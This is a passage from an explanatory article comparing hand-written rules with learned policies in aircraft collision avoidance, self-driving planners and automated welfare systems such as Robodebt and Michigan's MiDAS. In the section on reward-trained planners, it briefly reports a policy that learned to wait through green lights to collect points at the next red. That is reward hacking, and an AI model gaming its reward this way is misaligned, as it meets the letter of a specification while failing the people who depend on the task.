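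These counts aren't failure rates, because the algorithm was searching for failures. Several paths also came from the same start, so the 10 and 22 starting encounters are more informative than the 28 and 39 paths. They favor the same system as the averages do. Lee and colleagues judged all the ACAS X failures to be rare in practice, but not all of them were more far-fetched than the TCAS failures. Of the seven examples they describe in detail, their model gave the highest likelihood to an ACAS X failure in which one aircraft turned while climbing very fast. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both crews earlier and kept the aircraft apart.

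### Fifteen months of tuning by hand

Engineers, not the optimiser, set the system's priorities. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months in which engineers adjusted the optimiser's penalties, recomputed the table and compared it with TCAS, which ACAS X had to match or beat on every measure. The engineers went through nine versions and examined hundreds of encounters individually.

The first version already had a substantially lower collision risk than TCAS, but pilots could not have used it because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The optimiser had correctly minimised the penalties it was given, but the specification penalised reversals too lightly. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and set the penalty for a second one to infinity, which amounts to a written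 rule allowing only one reversal per encounter. By the ninth version, the system reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

Early versions also issued more instructions to climb or descend than TCAS, even though they issued fewer alerts overall. The engineers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one. This favoured gentler advice, such as levelling off, and disruptive alerts fell to 28 per cent below the TCAS level. The system then had to strengthen its initial advice 6 per cent more often.

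Nine versions in fifteen months is much faster than the nearly six years that the few changes in TCAS 7.1 took, although that time included formal validation. ACAS X also needed validation. The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and the American standards body RTCA accepted it in 2018.

Other hand-written parts of ACAS X remain outside the table. The system adds some penalties during flight, such as one that stops it from advising a descent close to the ground. It also uses the same coordination scheme as TCAS, and applies a very large penalty to any advice that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft.

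Both systems therefore share a fault: messages pass between pairs of aircraft, and nothing in the scheme settles a three-way conflict. Optimising the table would not remove this fault, because it is in the written scheme around the table. When Lee and colleagues stress-tested an early version of ACAS X with three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 starting encounters. In some of these, each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X instructed all three to hold the same vertical speed. The developers of both systems already knew of the problem and were working on it.

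### Flight trials and approval

Simulations also miss some problems. Before approval, the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, which revealed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts. In a later nine-month trial, airline pilots flew with the system on ordinary flights across the United States. According to Katz and colleagues, this trial showed that the traffic warnings and tracking software needed changes. A similar trial of TCAS had led its developers to raise the altitude below which it gives no alerts.

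The standard has changed since 2018. *ED-256A* (2023), a revision by the European standards body EUROCAE, includes changes engineers proposed while first implementing the system. In its 2022 validation, EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS X in Europe and monitoring it in service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed airlines to use either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1 from March 2025.

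Even after ACAS Xa was approved, EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear when the first aircraft with the system would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed supplies. By then at least 25,000 aircraft worldwide carried TCAS, the hand-written system, which has been in use for some three decades. The evidence that ACAS Xa is safer comes from simulations, with flight trials to check that they are realistic.

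Accident counts are unlikely to show soon whether ACAS X is safer than TCAS. Katz and colleagues put the current rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners, which fly more than 75 million hours a year, so one happens roughly every nine years. The collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 ended a gap of about that length. TCAS worked as intended in that accident, and a version of ACAS X for helicopters is still to come. If ACAS X reduced collisions by 20 per cent, the average gap would grow from about nine years to eleven, and it would take many decades to distinguish that change from chance. Both systems broadcast every resolution advisory they issue, so researchers can compare how often and in what situations they alert much sooner than they can compare collisions.

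## Do written planners drive more safely than learned ones?

Driving offers a more direct test of learned policies than ACAS X does, because researchers can test a written planner and a neural network on the same simulated streets. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that picks the car's path for the next few seconds, while separate perception software locates the road and other road users. Real roads have produced much more evidence than simulators, but no two fleets differ only in their planners.

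### How a written planner picks a path

PDM-Closed is the written planner that researchers most often use for comparison. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead. People choose the maximum acceleration *a*, the target speed *v*₀, the safety margin *s*\* and the exponent δ. Suppose *a* is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, *s*\* is 10 metres, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15. The car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared if the gap is 20 metres, and brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared if the gap is 5 metres.

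PDM-Closed runs this rule many times over and picks the best result:

1. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction.
2. It makes fifteen proposals, using five target speeds from 20 to 100 per cent of the limit, each on the lane's centre line or a metre to either side.
3. It simulates the car following each proposal for four seconds.
4. It scores each one for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and chooses the highest.

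PDM-Closed makes an emergency stop if its best proposal leads to a predicted collision within two seconds. People wrote the options and the scoring, but the planner chooses among them by search, so it is partly a computed policy. It can't change lanes because all fifteen proposals follow the same centre line.

### How learned planners pick one

Most learned planners imitate recorded human drivers, using a map and the recent movements of nearby traffic. Diffusion planners also imitate human drivers, but they train by learning to remove random noise added to recorded paths. To plan a path, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps until a plausible path remains.

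Other planners learn from reward. The planner that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe in *CaRL* receives this at each step:

reward = share of the route just completed × penalty factors − final penalty

A whole route is worth 100 points. Speeding lowers a penalty factor below 1, while a collision ends the drive and deducts one extra point. A car that crashes halfway therefore loses mainly the 50 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. An older reward gave the car points for matching a hand-written ideal speed. The car sometimes learned to sit through green lights, because standing still at the next red light reliably earned points.

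In self-play, a policy trains by driving among copies of itself. As *TerraZero* (2026) explains, the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new situations. GIGAFLOW, the best-known example in driving, trained this way on synthetic maps.

### How closed-loop tests score a planner

The usual test is nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the planner gets perfect information about its surroundings. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes background traffic that either repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does or reacts by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) rule.

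The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. An at-fault collision, leaving the road or driving the wrong way usually cuts a scenario's score to zero. Val14, the most commonly used scenario set, has 1,118 scenarios, so a one-point drop in the average score is equivalent to about eleven scenarios falling from 100 to zero.

Planners' scores can change greatly when they are tested in a closed loop. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that scored 86 for predicting where the human driver went, but only 50 to 54 when it had to drive. Its small errors accumulated until the car was somewhere the recordings didn't cover, and in one example it left the road. IDM scored only 38 at prediction but 76 to 77 at driving, ahead of every established learned planner they tested. PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 at driving, but it had an advantage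 because its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so it chose paths by roughly the same criteria as the test.

### Purely learned planners have caught up on ordinary scenarios

The gap has since narrowed. The scores below come from Jaeger and colleagues and from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own system combining a written planner with a learned one.

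| Planner | How it chooses | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Written | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned from reward | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned in self-play | | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with rule-based selection | 94.8 | 93.0 |
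| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* together | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic without training on any nuPlan data. It is closed-source, and others have found it hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites GIGAFLOW's reported figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The paper tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW, but the policies it trained performed worse.

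Average scores mix safety with progress and comfort, so the collision component is a better measure of safety. Jaeger and colleagues report that in reactive traffic it was 97.9 for the hand-written PDM-Closed, and 97.1 and 93.1 for the learned planners CaRL and Diffusion Planner. If a scenario scores zero on this component after an at-fault collision, that means roughly 23, 32 and 77 such collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The written planner was the safest of the three, but CaRL's score was much closer to PDM-Closed's than to Diffusion Planner's.

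A written planner also outscored a learned one when Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL in CARLA, a simulator with staged emergencies. PDM-Lite, a relative of PDM-Closed, scored 73 to CaRL's 64 and hit other vehicles half as often. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 kilometres an hour to CaRL's 16.4. But PDM-Lite received data from the simulator that no real car would have, identifying which emergency was coming, and it had special rules for some emergencies.

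### Twenty-five collisions each

Le Large and colleagues compared PDM-Closed, a written planner, with FlowDrive\* on Val14 in reactive traffic, and each had 25 at-fault collisions. FlowDrive\* is a hybrid in which a network generates candidate paths and a rule-based step selects among them. It also has the same written emergency check as PDM-Closed. The tie therefore doesn't show that a purely learned planner is as safe as a written one.

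The researchers then replaced the planners' own checks with a shared one. The original check worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at about 4 metres per second squared. The new one worked at all speeds and braked at 8 metres per second squared. If the new check rejected one planner's path, the car could take the other planner's, and it made an emergency stop only if the check rejected both.

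| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original check | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\*, shared check | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, shared check | 16 | 17 |

Adding the check to the combined system cut its collisions from 40 to 16, while switching from one planner to the other changed the count by at most two. Combining the planners improved the overall score but didn't reduce collisions more than the check alone did. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from checking at all speeds and how much came from braking harder.

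Le Large and colleagues inspected the remaining 16 collisions and attributed 12 to the benchmark. In some, a crash was unavoidable from the start, and in others the recorded data contained objects that weren't there. If the same 12 also affected the original planners, each had about 13 genuine collisions, and the shared check prevented most of them. The 1,118 scenarios total less than five hours of driving, so 25 collisions is one every 11 minutes. No car with that record would be allowed on the road, so the absolute rate means little.

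### Jaywalkers, dense traffic and crashed cars

The planners differed more in unusual situations. The interPlan benchmark adds obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. Le Large and colleagues report these scores, with ten scenarios of each type:

| Situation | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive\* | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 54 | 78 | 86 |
| Changing lanes in dense traffic | 62 | 39 | 63 |
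| Changing lanes in light traffic | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Crashed cars in the road | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All 80 scenarios | 43 | 44 | 54 |

The two planners' total scores are almost equal, but FlowDrive\* did much better with jaywalkers and PDM-Closed did much better in dense traffic. Neither planner could get past crashed cars on its own, but Mosaic sometimes did by switching between their proposals. Each row covers only ten scenarios, so a single run can change a score by up to ten points.

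Other learned planners did badly with jaywalkers. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports jaywalker scores of 48 for PDM-Closed, 7 for Diffusion Planner, and 13 for Diffusion-ES, which refines learned paths with an evolutionary search. Fan and colleagues attribute Diffusion-ES's low score to collisions with pedestrians who appeared suddenly. Diffusion-ES scored 52 for overtaking, compared with 9 for PDM-Closed, so its bold driving helped it overtake but hurt its performance with jaywalkers.

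In scenarios with jaywalkers, plain IDM scored 66 and beat the other planners, including PDM-Closed, a more elaborate written planner that contains IDM. According to *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it evaluates possible speeds, and in one case it avoided a collision by swerving around the pedestrians at high speed.

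PDM-Closed scores low on interPlan largely because it doesn't change lanes. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a hand-written extension of PDM-Closed that can use neighbouring lanes, replans its route at every step and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. RAD scored 72, against 42 for PDM-Closed and 40 for LAD, the paper's learned planner. Combining RAD and LAD raised the score only to 74.

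Many of the "hard" cases were hard only for a planner that lacked a basic manoeuvre, which people could add by hand. But Ghosh and colleagues had the advantage of knowing where PDM-Closed failed, much like R1's maintainers, who wrote new rules after each batch of problem reports. RAD also isn't purely hand-written, because some of its candidate paths come from clustering recordings of human drivers.

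### Traffic that behaved like the written planner

Reactive traffic in nuPlan follows IDM, the same rule PDM-Closed uses to build its proposals. IDM vehicles keep to the centre of their lane and respond mainly to whatever is directly ahead, so they don't edge aside for a turning car the way a human driver might. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaced the most relevant of these vehicles with ones driven by a diffusion model trained on real traffic.

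| Planner | Random cases, IDM traffic | Random cases, learned traffic | Hard cases, IDM traffic | Hard cases, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF, another imitator | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

When learned vehicles replaced the IDM traffic, PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner in random cases shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. In hard cases, PDM-Closed went from 6.4 points ahead to 8.4 behind. The recorded human driver (last row) scored only 76 among IDM vehicles but 94 among the learned ones, which suggests that the results changed because the IDM traffic had been lowering the scores of cars that drove like people.

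The new traffic may in turn favour planners trained by imitation, since its vehicles were trained on similar recordings. Researchers also chose the hard cases partly because PDM-Closed did badly on them, which puts it at a disadvantage in both kinds of traffic. Not every learned planner gained from the new traffic, and an older one that works from images of the map lost two points in random cases and one in hard cases. Even so, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67 when only the other vehicles changed, so simplified traffic accounted for some of the written planner's advantage.

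### Sixteen textbook planners on one car's perception

All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested written planners on the imperfect output of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model in which one trained neural network turns camera images into a planned path. Look froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

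The sixteen replacements combined four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive it. The best used a search called hybrid A\*, which joins short arcs that a car could follow and checks the car's whole outline against obstacles. An optimiser then chose steering and acceleration for the next three seconds, weighing comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles. This planner is closer to a computed policy than to a list of rules. A random search had also tuned the optimiser's weights on another dataset, though Look did no tuning on the test.

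The HUGSIM simulator renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and inserts extra cars. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by scores for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own learned planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower, with the best reaching 41.8. Only six of the nine gains were more than twice their standard error. The second-best planner scored 41.0 using the same optimiser as the best but a different path search, so the top score probably wasn't just luck from testing sixteen planners.

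| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

UniAD's learned planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the hand-written textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner's path search handles stationary objects easily because it treats them as blocked areas and goes around them. When another car steered at the vehicle, the textbook planner was no safer than UniAD's, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't anticipate the turn. In the worst cases, the textbook planner was hit because it drove more slowly than UniAD's planner, which had already passed when the other car arrived.

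Caution explains part of the gain. The textbook planner pulled away more slowly, and it crashed within the first four seconds in 70 runs, compared with 125 for UniAD's planner. But its advantage was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either the perception or the planning could be the cause.

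The main limitation is that Look tested only one end-to-end model, UniAD, which dates from 2023. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, above every textbook planner. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around a standing car. nuPlan does penalise this, and the planner that won on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 there in replayed traffic, 11 points below PDM-Closed.

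### Traffic signs that nobody programmed

Planners of both kinds can score well in these tests while ignoring traffic signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) has 5,800 test scenes built around rules such as speed limits, one-way streets and giving way to pedestrians. A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of runs. Versions of the written IDM scored 7 to 9 per cent, CaRL scored 2.9 per cent, and PlanT-2, which learned by imitation, scored 5.9 per cent.

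The low scores are unsurprising, since nobody had given these planners the sign rules. Once they had the rules, the planners improved by similar amounts. With explicit limits on their actions near each sign, such as hard braking before a stop line, IDM rose to 77 per cent and CaRL to 80. Smirnova and colleagues also retrained PlanT-2 on examples of rule-following driving, without those limits, and it reached 72 per cent. When they hid the signs' identity from the retrained network, its success rate on a sample of scenes dropped from 73 to 15 per cent, so it had learned to use the signs.

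### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's 2019 report traced the car's failure to brake largely to rules that Uber's engineers had written.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle and unknown object, and later settled on bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software did not use her earlier positions to predict where she would go. When it reclassified an object as unknown, it usually treated that object as stationary. The software tracked her for more than four seconds as she walked steadily towards the car's path, without predicting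 that she would enter it.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. During it, the system checked the hazard and the human operator could take over, while the car travelled about 19 metres. After the delay, the system would brake at full strength only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

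The delay probably didn't make the collision unavoidable, though it has had more attention than the handling of reclassified objects. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from the pedestrian and needed at least 26 metres to stop at the system's maximum braking. Braking then would have reduced the impact speed, perhaps enough to save her life. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped.

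These were specification errors, and a learned planner fed the same broken tracks might have made the same mistake. The harm also depended on how Uber ran its tests. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had also cut its test crews from two operators per car to one. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the remaining operator looking at a phone, and it criticised Uber's weak oversight of its operators.

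### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless cars. Its driving software relies heavily on learned models, but a separate layer checks the paths they generate, so its safety record is that of a hybrid system. By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that it had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

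These differences are large, and the injury figures are based on enough crashes that chance can't explain them. But 127 million miles is too few to compare fatality rates, because American drivers as a whole have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo's cars have also made the same mistake twice. In December 2023, two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo corrected the software and filed a recall.

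In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December, and the NTSB opened an investigation the following month. None of the reported incidents injured anyone, so a count of injury crashes would have missed them all. A rule to stop for school buses is easy to write, but following it also requires perception software that recognises the bus and its flashing lights. It isn't clear from public accounts which part of the system failed.

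### Tesla's move from written code to a network

Tesla came closer than anyone to a before-and-after comparison. In early 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with neural networks trained on video. But a human driver must supervise the car, so Tesla's crash figures measure the driver and the software together, and they leave out software mistakes that the driver corrects in time to prevent a crash.

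Tesla reported in November 2025 that cars using the system travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The company's cars are newer than average, and their drivers choose when to switch the system on, so this comparison is weak evidence of how safely the network drives.

In October 2025 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the system engaged, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. An inquiry opened a year earlier concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12 to customers. Regulators have therefore found cause for concern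 both before and after the switch. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many violations went unreported.

### Why road statistics can't isolate the planner

Waymo's cars and Teslas differ in several ways, any of which could affect the crash rate as much as the planner does. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and cameras, and they operate in areas that the company has mapped in detail. Teslas rely on cameras and drive almost anywhere. Remote staff can advise Waymo's cars, while a Tesla has a person behind the wheel. Both companies also update their software often, so a record that spans several years covers many policies. No large fleet with a purely written planner exists for comparison.

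A fair road test would change only the planner and keep the cars, sensors and streets the same, as Look did in simulation. It would assign planners to cars at random. It would also need a very large fleet. Suppose the cars had one injury crash per million miles with the first planner and 20 per cent fewer with the second. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, the test would need about 350 million miles of driving with each planner.

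## How much harm can a simple rule do at scale?

The rules that failed in Uber's test car caused harm in a single crash. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government applied a much simpler rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights (two-week periods) and demanded money from people whose benefit claims didn't match the result.

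### How Robodebt billed people who owed nothing

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the tax office figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Recipients who had reported less had to explain the difference or face a demand for repayment.

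Take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar takes off 50 cents. A casual worker has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims $6,500. She then works for the other 13 at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, and she owes nothing. The program would calculate:

assumed income = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

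assumed entitlement = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight

alleged overpayment = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850

The department automatically added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings her bill to $6,435, almost everything she received. If her employer had given the exact dates she worked, the program would have found no debt, but employers only had to name the financial year.

Income averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Benefit recipients often have irregular earnings, and Parliament had encouraged them to take work that pays irregularly. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, counted more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 that promoted part-time and casual work.

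Before Robodebt, the department used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. Staff checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details. A Royal Commission found that Robodebt shifted the work of gathering those details to recipients (overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online.

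In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. It expanded the scheme anyway, without a proper evaluation. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

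### What Robodebt cost

The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and cutting current benefits. The judge also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

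In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added A$112 million. Documents from the Royal Commission then gave the claimants grounds to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025). The court approved that sum in June 2026, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid any part of a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments should start in mid-2028.

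SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include cancelled debts that nobody had paid, because A$1.763 billion in debts plus the two settlements comes to A$2.42 billion. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

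### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a harsher consequence. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in use from October 2013, averaged a claimant's income over each quarter, according to the federal court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.* Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven without work.

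An apparent discrepancy triggered a questionnaire, and written logic trees were used to interpret the answers. Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to return the form, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state's auditor found that many people never received notice of the accusation. Michigan Public (2016) reported that they had 30 days to contest it and could then lose wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the alleged fraud. The agency later acknowledged that most cases from 2013 to 2015 received no human review at any stage, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

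The state measured the error rate itself. An early partial review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The full results appeared in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover fraud penalties that nobody had appealed:

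| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. The agency said that in most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. In others, it had assumed that people earned their quarterly wages in weeks when they hadn't worked. MiDAS often identified overpayments correctly, but its specification wrongly treated an overpayment or an unreturned form as proof of intent.

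Investigators probably caught some of these mistakes, but the table can't show how many, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest. A reversal rate of 44 per cent is also very high for a process that included a person.

The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. A separate class action ended in January 2024, when a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the class left out most of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused because it included only those who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a hearing. Another case sought to hold the agency's leaders personally liable. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system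 in June 2023 but ruled that the leaders did not have to face a jury.

### The Dutch benefits scandal: a learned score and a written penalty

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to screen applications for childcare benefits, and people often blame that model for the scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. The authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, a model fitted to past applications gave new ones a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and ruled this discriminatory.

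The model influenced whom the authority checked, but a written rule determined how much it reclaimed. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000 (five-sixths), and the parent can prove payment of only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportional rule would pay five-sixths of the €11,500 in proven costs, or €9,583, and reclaim €417. The all-or-nothing rule would reclaim €10,000, about 24 times as much.

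If the model doubled a family's chance of a check, it also unfairly doubled the family's expected loss. In this example, the written rule multiplied the loss by 24 for every family with the same gap in its paperwork, regardless of how the authority had selected them. A human fraud team also caught many parents regardless of their score, because it investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects.

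More than 40,000 parents have qualified as victims. Compensation figures don't separate those the model selected from the rest, so it is unknown how much of the harm began with the score. The discrimination itself harmed families, even those who passed the check. But most of the financial ruin came from the rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

### Amsterdam tests a model and stops

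Amsterdam built its Smart Check model with that scandal in mind. The model scored welfare applications so that caseworkers could investigate the ones most likely to contain errors. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of it in June 2025.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a learned model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a person can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations, then measured how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, presumably because other characteristics were correlated with nationality. Developers then gave some training cases more weight, which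 reduced the difference in tests.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

Amsterdam's learned model did far less harm than Robodebt because the city tested it on a small group, measured the errors and stopped. A high score also led only to an investigation by a person. Amsterdam could have tested a hand-written checklist in the same way, and Australia could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips before sending 20,000 letters a week. Amsterdam was unusually careful, so its example is weak evidence of how other agencies use learned models.

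### How two copies of an automation emptied an address record

Hand-written automation can also do widespread harm without making judgements about people. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, many of which rely on its database, DynamoDB. Programs find the database through an address record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, AWS's automation emptied the record for its northern Virginia region, so programs could no longer find the database there, although it was still running.

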